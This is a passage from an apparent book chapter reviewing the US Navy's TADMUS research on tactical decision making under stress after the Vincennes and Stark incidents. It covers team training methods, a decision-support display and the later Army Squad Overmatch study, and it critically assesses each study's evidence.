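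Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, name two incidents that prompted the program, the Vincennes shootdown and the attack on the frigate USS Stark the year before. The Stark's captain had judged the aircraft that attacked his ship to be harmless as it approached, and held fire. Training that only made crews slower to fire would have helped the Vincennes's captain but not the Stark's.

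In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study Initial Design*, Riffenburgh (1991) wrote that the program aimed to help people make good decisions in stressful situations, and that it was a misunderstanding to read its name as an attempt to make crews calmer. The results should therefore be judged by the crews' decisions rather than their calmness, since a calm crew can still misread an altitude.

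### Six consoles and a doubtful aircraft

*Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Susan Hutchins and Duffy, 1993) describes the simulator. Susan Hutchins was a Navy researcher, not to be confused with Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation teams. The simulator had six networked personal computers, one each for a captain, a tactical action officer, a ship's air-warfare coordinator, a tactical information coordinator, an identification supervisor and an electronic-warfare supervisor. It had no seat for a second adviser like Golf Whiskey. Operators could select an aircraft and see its altitude, speed, range and IFF replies as numbers. The simulator recorded each voice circuit separately, so researchers had the kind of internal conversations that were missing from the Vincennes evidence.

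In one scenario Riffenburgh describes, the crew's cruiser is escorting another U.S. ship, the La Salle, in the Persian Gulf. An aircraft appears from behind Iran's mountains at 8,000 feet, on an erratic course that will take it within about five miles of the La Salle. It does not answer challenges. Then the crew picks up a distress call from a pilot who claims to be an Iraqi escaping from internment in Iran. At 32 miles, the aircraft has descended to 5,000 feet and is heading for the La Salle at 400 knots, and the crew must decide how to respond.

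Researchers could make a scenario harder mainly by adding workload or ambiguity. An early account of the program by Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Jeffrey Grossman appeared in *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (Collyer, 1992). They planned to raise workload by giving each operator more tasks at once, and to increase time pressure by having aircraft appear closer to the ship. They would make an aircraft more ambiguous by withholding information about it, such as an IFF reply. They also planned to play recordings of unrelated CIC conversations in the background.

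Real air defense is ambiguous even when every sensor works. Hutchins and colleagues explain that crews generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between. Flight 655 was between those altitudes for its last minute. To judge whether such an aircraft is a threat, a crew may have to combine about a dozen facts, several of which change as the aircraft approaches.

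The Orlando laboratory also built a simpler, single-computer task for more tightly controlled studies. Hseu, Volp and colleagues (1992) explain in *A Performance Assessment Task for Examining Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that the researcher decides whether the facts about each radar contact agree, are partly inconsistent or openly conflict. The user looks up the facts in menus and labels the contact. The task suits studies of how one person weighs evidence, but researchers can't use it to study how an error spreads through a crew.

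The designers deliberately left the six-console scenarios unresolved, so crews never learned what an aircraft had been or whether a missile had worked. This was realistic, and it kept one decision from influencing the next, but it meant researchers could not score crews by counting correct identifications. Riffenburgh proposed to score them against the consensus of experienced officers who had worked through the same scenario. Their consensus would show what trained people typically do, which is not necessarily right. If experienced officers tend to treat a silent aircraft as hostile, a crew with the same habit would score well.

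### What the first crews got wrong

In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins and Kowalski (1993) reported on ten pilot sessions used as a baseline. An expert watched each run and wrote a report on the team's mistakes. The reports listed 148 errors in 14 categories.

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Losing the tactical picture | 33 |
| Not acting on a report from within the team | 21 |
| Being slow to detect and respond to an important contact | 15 |
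| Not informing higher authority | 11 |
| Not verifying a reported track | 6 |
| Not using reported sensor information | 5 |
| Giving a warning too early | 2 |

Montford's "possible COMAIR" on the Vincennes fits the second row. In 21 cases someone had made a report and nobody acted on it, so teaching juniors to speak up would not have helped. The counts are only a rough guide to how common each error is, because 18 of the 33 lost pictures came from a single scenario, and Hutchins and Kowalski do not say how many chances the crews had to make each error.

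Transcripts of the sessions show that in one scenario, crew members repeatedly used the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant a hostile one, both in reports and in orders to act against it. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, add that people remembered track 7003 as 7033, recalled a climbing aircraft as descending or the reverse, and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. They blame these slips on the limits of short-term memory. Crews also kept their first assessment of an aircraft for a whole scenario, regardless of what they learned later.

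These findings bear on the dispute over the false descent. Experienced people in a laboratory mixed up track numbers and reversed the direction of altitude changes while busy but not under fire, so both mistakes can happen under much less stress than a battle causes. Captain Rogers described a different error, which neither better memory nor staying calm would have prevented. He remembered the old track number correctly, but by then it belonged to another aircraft.

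### Four ways to rate a team

The program needed measures that did not depend on knowing the right answer, so its researchers rated how crews worked together. They began with a longer list of behaviors and later settled on four dimensions. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith) describes these as information exchange, communication, supporting behavior, and initiative and leadership. *A Team Training Field Research Study* (Johnston, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) lists behaviors that belong to them. The utterances in this table are invented for a crew like that of the Vincennes.

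| Dimension | What a rater looks for | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Passing on what others need before they ask, and using all available sources | "One Mode II reply on 4131, none on three later queries." | "It's an F-14." |
| Communication | Complete, brief and clear reports | "Track 4131, altitude 12,000 feet, range 12 miles." | "He's at twelve now." |
| Supporting behavior | Correcting errors and helping a colleague who is overloaded | "Check your range gate. That reply may be from the airfield." | "IFF is your job." |
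| Initiative and leadership | Giving guidance and stating priorities | "Leave the boats to me. Read me that altitude twice." | "Somebody sort out that track." |

Information exchange is easy to confuse with communication. The first concerns which facts reach other people, and the second concerns how well the speaker words them. "It's an F-14" is clear but leaves out the evidence, while "He's at twelve now" passes on a useful fact ambiguously.

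Performing well on all four dimensions would have made most of the known failures on the Vincennes less likely. But raters judge how people report, so they can give a false report high marks if it is delivered well. The ship's tactical information coordinator volunteered information, showed initiative and tried to help officers he thought were distracted. A rater who could not see his display might have rated him higher than anyone else in air alley.

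### Training crews to volunteer information

Team members can ask one another for what they need when workload is light, but under heavy workload the questions and answers take up time. Daniel Serfaty, Elliot Entin and colleagues therefore reasoned that good teams switch to implicit coordination when workload is heavy, with people anticipating what others need and sending it without being asked. Team adaptation and coordination training, which Serfaty, Entin and Joan Johnston described in 1998, teaches crews to make this switch.

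Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analyzed an early test. Twelve teams took part, six at the Naval Postgraduate School in California and six at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers in Rhode Island. The California teams had five members each, with a tactical action officer in charge and nobody playing the captain. Each team worked through one easier and one harder scenario, received its training or none, and then worked through two more scenarios.

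The trained teams learned to recognize signs of stress in themselves and their colleagues, and to help a member who was overloaded. They watched videos of good and bad teamwork and practiced on two scenarios. A third of the teams had the same training, but their tactical action officer also gave a short situation report every three minutes, so that everyone knew his view of the situation and needed to report only what differed from it. Observers rated teamwork and performance on scales from 1 to 7.

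| Mean rating | No training | Training | Training with situation reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance before | 3.56 | 3.56 | 4.69 |
| Performance after | 3.58 | 4.28 | 5.52 |
| Teamwork before | 3.40 | 3.54 | 4.56 |
| Teamwork after | 3.53 | 4.26 | 5.42 |

Both trained groups improved by 0.7 to 0.9 points, while the untrained group hardly changed. The differences between the three conditions were statistically significant. But the figures don't show that the situation reports helped. The teams that used them were already more than a point ahead before training, and their scores then were higher than the other trained teams' scores after training. Green did not test the difference between the two trained groups.

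Several features of the experiment also make the benefit of training itself less certain. The trained teams had two extra practice runs in the simulator, so familiarity with it may explain part of their gain. Different observers rated the teams at the two schools, and their ratings followed different patterns. Johnston, Paris and Smith later wrote that getting raters to agree on the performance scale had been a major difficulty. Green's analysis also counts each team twice, once for the easier scenario and once for the harder one. Because two scores from the same team tend to be similar, this makes the evidence from the 12 teams look stronger than it is.

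The experiment supports the claim that the training improves teamwork in a simulator. It can't show that the training protects crews against stress, because the level of stress in the scenarios had no significant effect on the ratings. Green doubted that any laboratory could reproduce the stress felt at sea, and pointed out that one silent aircraft on a threatening course might worry a crew as much as a crowded screen.

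Observers in the experiment also counted how often people requested information, passed it on and acknowledged it. Dividing the number of transfers by the number of requests gives a measure of anticipation. A crew that passes on 40 items and makes 10 requests has a ratio of 4, which would rise to 8 if it made only five requests. According to the theory, the ratio should rise when a crew learns to coordinate implicitly. Green analyzed the ratings but not these counts.

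A high ratio is a doubtful goal for a crew that may be wrong. On the Vincennes, each unrequested report of a descent would have raised the ratio, and Golf Whiskey would have lowered it by asking, "What altitude do you read, and at what range?" Every question counts as a failure to anticipate someone's need, but some questions are checks, and a captain most needs those before firing.

Situation reports involve a similar risk. They tell everybody what the leader thinks, which helps people notice which of their facts would surprise him but may also lead them to see what he expects. Green warned that crews need training to speak up when they disagree with the report, because an operator may know a critical fact that the leader doesn't. Under a rule of one report every three minutes, the leader would have given about two during Flight 655's seven minutes in the air. After the second, a crew member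 with contrary evidence would have had to contradict the leader's stated view of the aircraft.

### Learning a colleague's job

A crew member has to know a teammate's job to anticipate what that teammate needs. In cross-training, people study or practice their teammates' work. The Orlando researchers expected this to build the shared mental models that Cannon-Bowers and Salas had proposed. For example, an identification supervisor might spend an hour at the tactical action officer's console and learn that the large screen shows a label but not the reason for it.

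Collyer presents cross-training as a hypothesis still to be tested. In 1999, Johnston, Paris and Smith cited research by Blickensderfer, Cannon-Bowers and Salas which found that communication improved when team members knew what information the others needed. Johnston and colleagues summarize that research in one sentence, without giving the sample or effect size, so their summary supports little more than the direction of the result.

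Cross-training is more clearly connected to known accidents than most of the other methods, because it teaches crew members about equipment and roles, which is knowledge they can safely share. A colleague who understood the IFF range gate could have questioned the Mode II reply on the Vincennes, and a Patriot director who had recently worked in a battery's shelter might have remembered what "ready" does in automatic mode.

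### Practice under stress

*Team Exposure Stress Training (TEST)* (Samman and Milham, 2005) describes three phases of stress exposure training. Trainees first learn what stressors to expect and how their bodies and minds may react. Then they practice specific skills with feedback. Finally, they use those skills while the instructor gradually adds stress.

The first part, telling people what to expect, has the best support. Samman and Milham summarize a 1996 experiment by Inzana, Driskell, Salas and Johnston in which people who were told beforehand what a stressful task would be like felt less anxious, were more confident and made fewer errors than people who were not. The warning seems to help because a pounding heart is less distracting to people who expect it.

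In *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, McCarthy, Johnston and Paris illustrate the skills with two versions of a CIC scene from their computer course. In both, a supervisor loses the data link that supplies an aircraft's altitude. In the first, he shouts "Why have I lost link?" over the net, blames two colleagues and leaves the rest of the team waiting for direction. In the second, he relaxes his neck, tells himself he can handle the problem and asks the others what has happened. He learns that the link's frequency has changed and restores the link.

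This supervisor knows that something is wrong, but stress stops him from fixing it. The air-warfare coordinator on the Vincennes may have been in that position when he kept pressing the wrong buttons, and such training might have helped him. Golf Whiskey's problem was that he trusted the operators, and nothing in his account suggests that slower breathing would have made him look at his read-out.

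The training was also mainly for individuals. In 2005, about 15 years after the program began, Samman and Milham wrote that there had been little stress training for whole teams. They proposed a version of team stress training for soldiers fighting in cities.

### Building and attacking an explanation

An early TADMUS analysis found that captains and tactical action officers assessed the situation mostly by matching it to a familiar pattern. According to Morrison and colleagues, matching accounted for 87% of the information exchanges involved, and building a story to explain facts that fit no pattern accounted for 12%. Matching is fast and usually right, but a crew that has matched an aircraft to "attacking fighter" has little reason to keep assessing it.

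Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson developed critical-thinking training for such cases. Crew members explain a track with a story about its identity, origin and intent. They then test the story by looking for facts it does not explain, asking what they would have to assume to keep it, and trying to build a different story from the same facts.

Anyone who believed the story that Flight 655 was an attacking F-14 had to explain why the aircraft was emitting no radar signal, why it never returned a Mode II reply, and why it was flying inside an airway. The pilot might have switched off the radar and the military transponder and used the airway as cover, but a story becomes less likely with every assumption it needs. If three independent assumptions each have an even chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only one in eight. The rival story, that the aircraft was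 an airliner that had left late, needed only one assumption to explain the unanswered warnings, which was that the pilots were not listening to the distress frequency or did not realize that the calls were for them.

The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, which is the cause of the false descent in expectation-based explanations. A crew using it would also have had a use for Montford's remark, because they would have been comparing two stories and the remark favored the second. McCarthy and colleagues list critical thinking, stress exposure and leader training among the methods that experiments had shown to improve performance, but they give no figures.

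The main limit of the exercise is time. A crew would have to question its explanation before the last minute, while someone was free to do so, and the Vincennes crew was busy fighting gunboats. The exercise also assumes that the crew's information is correct. If the crew believes a false report that the aircraft is descending, an attacking fighter fits that report better than an airliner does, and careful reasoning will lead the crew further from the truth.

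### Crews that review their own mistakes

In guided team self-correction, the crew reviews its own performance after each exercise while a leader steers the discussion. Johnston, Paris and Smith describe a version called Team Dimensional Training. The crew first agrees on teamwork goals, then runs a scenario while observers record good and bad examples under each of the four dimensions. Afterward, an instructor takes the members through the events and then through the dimensions one at a time. The members must recall specific moments, describe their effects, and agree on what to do differently.

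On the second run, the crew member playing the captain leads the briefing and the review, and the instructor rarely intervenes. A leader who asks, "Where did I miss something you told me?" invites juniors to criticize a senior when doing so carries no risk, which may make it easier for them to speak up in the next exercise. McCarthy and colleagues write that the program's research had shown instructors to be most useful when they gave feedback on how the team worked and got members to correct themselves. That agrees with the student experiments in which leaders weighted their advisers better when given feedback on the process.

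People remember exercises poorly, so the observers' notes and a replay are important to the review. Without them, a crew that wrongly remembers an aircraft descending will discuss how well it responded to a descent that never happened. At sea, a crew may never learn what a passing aircraft was, but it could still replay the track and compare the recorded altitudes with what people said on the net.

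### A display that shows the altitude's history

The San Diego laboratory tried to make some of these mistakes harder to make with a decision-support display for the captain and the tactical action officer. The display presented data the ship already had, using pictures instead of the numbers shown on older consoles.

Morrison and colleagues describe the display's main parts. One panel plots an aircraft's altitude against its range from the ship and replays its past path each time someone selects the aircraft. Another summarizes the current figures, with an arrow for rising, level or falling altitude. A row of small buttons keeps the most important aircraft in view. A panel called "basis for assessment" lists the evidence for and against the computer's assessment of an aircraft, along with the assumptions that assessment requires. Crews in critical-thinking training are asked to do nearly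 the same thing in their heads.

Such a display would have helped under nearly every explanation of the false descent. A crew member who expected a dive would have seen a line going up, and one who confused range with altitude would have found them on different axes. If someone had called up the second aircraft numbered 4474, the plot would have shown it 110 miles away. The captain could also have seen the display himself instead of relying on a voice net.

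In the main test, eight experienced teams each worked through four crowded, ambiguous scenarios, two with the ordinary displays alone and two with an earlier version of the new display added. The order varied from team to team. Each team was compared with itself, so differences in skill between teams could not produce the result. With the new display, teams asked significantly fewer questions to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical aircraft early on, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers checked once a minute where the officers were looking, and on average found them looking at the new display in 66% of checks.

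The results are encouraging, but more defensive action is good only when the threat is real, as it was for the Stark. The reported measures do not show whether the display reduced mistaken engagements. The researchers also could not tell which panels had helped. In the next version, they dropped the panel for comparison with the profiles of known threats because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended.

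Asking fewer questions may also be a disadvantage. A question to an operator wastes time if the display is right, but it might be the crew's only chance to find out that the computer has merged two tracks or mistaken a friendly jet for a missile. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, had a clear display and asked too little about it.

In the pilot sessions, some supporting crew members passed information late or badly, which hurt experienced captains. Hutchins and Kowalski therefore decided to fill the four supporting seats with trained confederates for the display experiments. This makes captains easier to compare, but it also excludes real supporting crew, the group among whom the false reports on the Vincennes began.

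### The combined test, and a mistake too rare to count

The last TADMUS experiment was meant to test the training and the display together, using full six-person teams. Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare eight teams that had both with eight that had neither. All the program's training would have taken about 12½ hours, so they cut it to 5½. The shorter course kept decision making and teamwork but left out the lessons on managing stress, even though TADMUS stands for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. When they described the plan in 1999, half of the 16 teams had taken part.

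Any advantage for the first group would be hard to attribute to one cause, because those teams would have a new display, extra training and two days in the laboratory, while the others would have one day. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, which helps a little to separate the effects of the two, but no group was to have the training alone.

The Navy wanted fewer cases like the Vincennes, but mistaken engagements are far too rare to study in a laboratory, so researchers throughout the program measured ratings, reports and the timing of actions instead. These are sensible substitutes, but nobody has shown how closely they track mistaken engagements in service. Suppose crews wrongly fire at one in 1,000 doubtful aircraft, and training halves that rate. If eight trained and eight untrained teams each faced 12 such aircraft, each group would face 96 in total. There is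 an 87% chance that neither group would wrongly fire even once, and the experiment would then find no difference.

Researchers could avoid this problem by staging the mistake in the simulator. A confederate would report that an aircraft was descending while every display showed it climbing, and the researchers would count how many trained and untrained captains checked the displays. Other scenarios would need a correct report of a real attack, since a crew that stopped to check everything would pass the first test but respond too slowly to save the ship in the second.

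### From warships to infantry squads

The Army later used several of these methods in Squad Overmatch, which trained infantry squads to treat casualties while still fighting. The program combined first aid, reading people and places for signs of danger, stress exposure, the Navy's four dimensions of teamwork, and guided self-correction. The 2019 study by Johnston, Phillips, and colleagues is one of the few tests of this training with existing units outdoors.

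Eight squads totaling 72 soldiers took part. Four had three and a half days of classes, computer simulations and live exercises in a mock village with role-players, sniper fire and artificial wounds. The other four had one day of live exercises with the Army's usual reviews. Experts used a checklist to count the expected actions each squad carried out in the two live scenarios that both groups faced.

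| Expected casualty-care and tactical actions carried out | Longer training | One day |
|---|---|---|
| First shared scenario | 55% | 40% |
| Second shared scenario | 78% | 38% |

The gap of about 40 percentage points in the second scenario is large, and the squads with longer training also reviewed their own mistakes more thoroughly. But the researchers could not assign squads at random, and scheduling prevented one of the four squads with longer training from finishing, leaving three to compare with four. The longer course also included an extra live exercise and a computer model of the same village. The raters consulted the instructors after each scenario, so they presumably knew which squads had taken the longer course. The whole package probably works better than a single day of exercises, but the study does not show how much the teamwork lessons contributed.

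Both groups of soldiers rated their squad's cohesion, confidence, teamwork and performance highly, with no significant difference between them, although one group was carrying out about twice as many of the expected actions by the end. Those with longer training did rate their squad's ability to notice and understand what was happening significantly higher, at 3.46 against 3.23 on a four-point scale. Similarly, a captain may learn little about how well a crew works together by asking its members.

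Studies with so few teams are more convincing when many of them agree. In 2008 Salas and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, that covered 2,650 teams and found that team training had a moderate positive effect on average. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli estimated that structured reviews after a task improve performance by 20% to 25%. The gains in the TADMUS experiments were therefore probably not all due to chance or to lenient raters.

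These averages come from many kinds of team and mostly describe ordinary performance, so a crew that works 20% better will not necessarily make 20% fewer mistaken engagements. The reduction could be larger if most such mistakes begin with a poorly worded report or an unanswered doubt, or close to zero if most begin with a false track that looks the same on every display.
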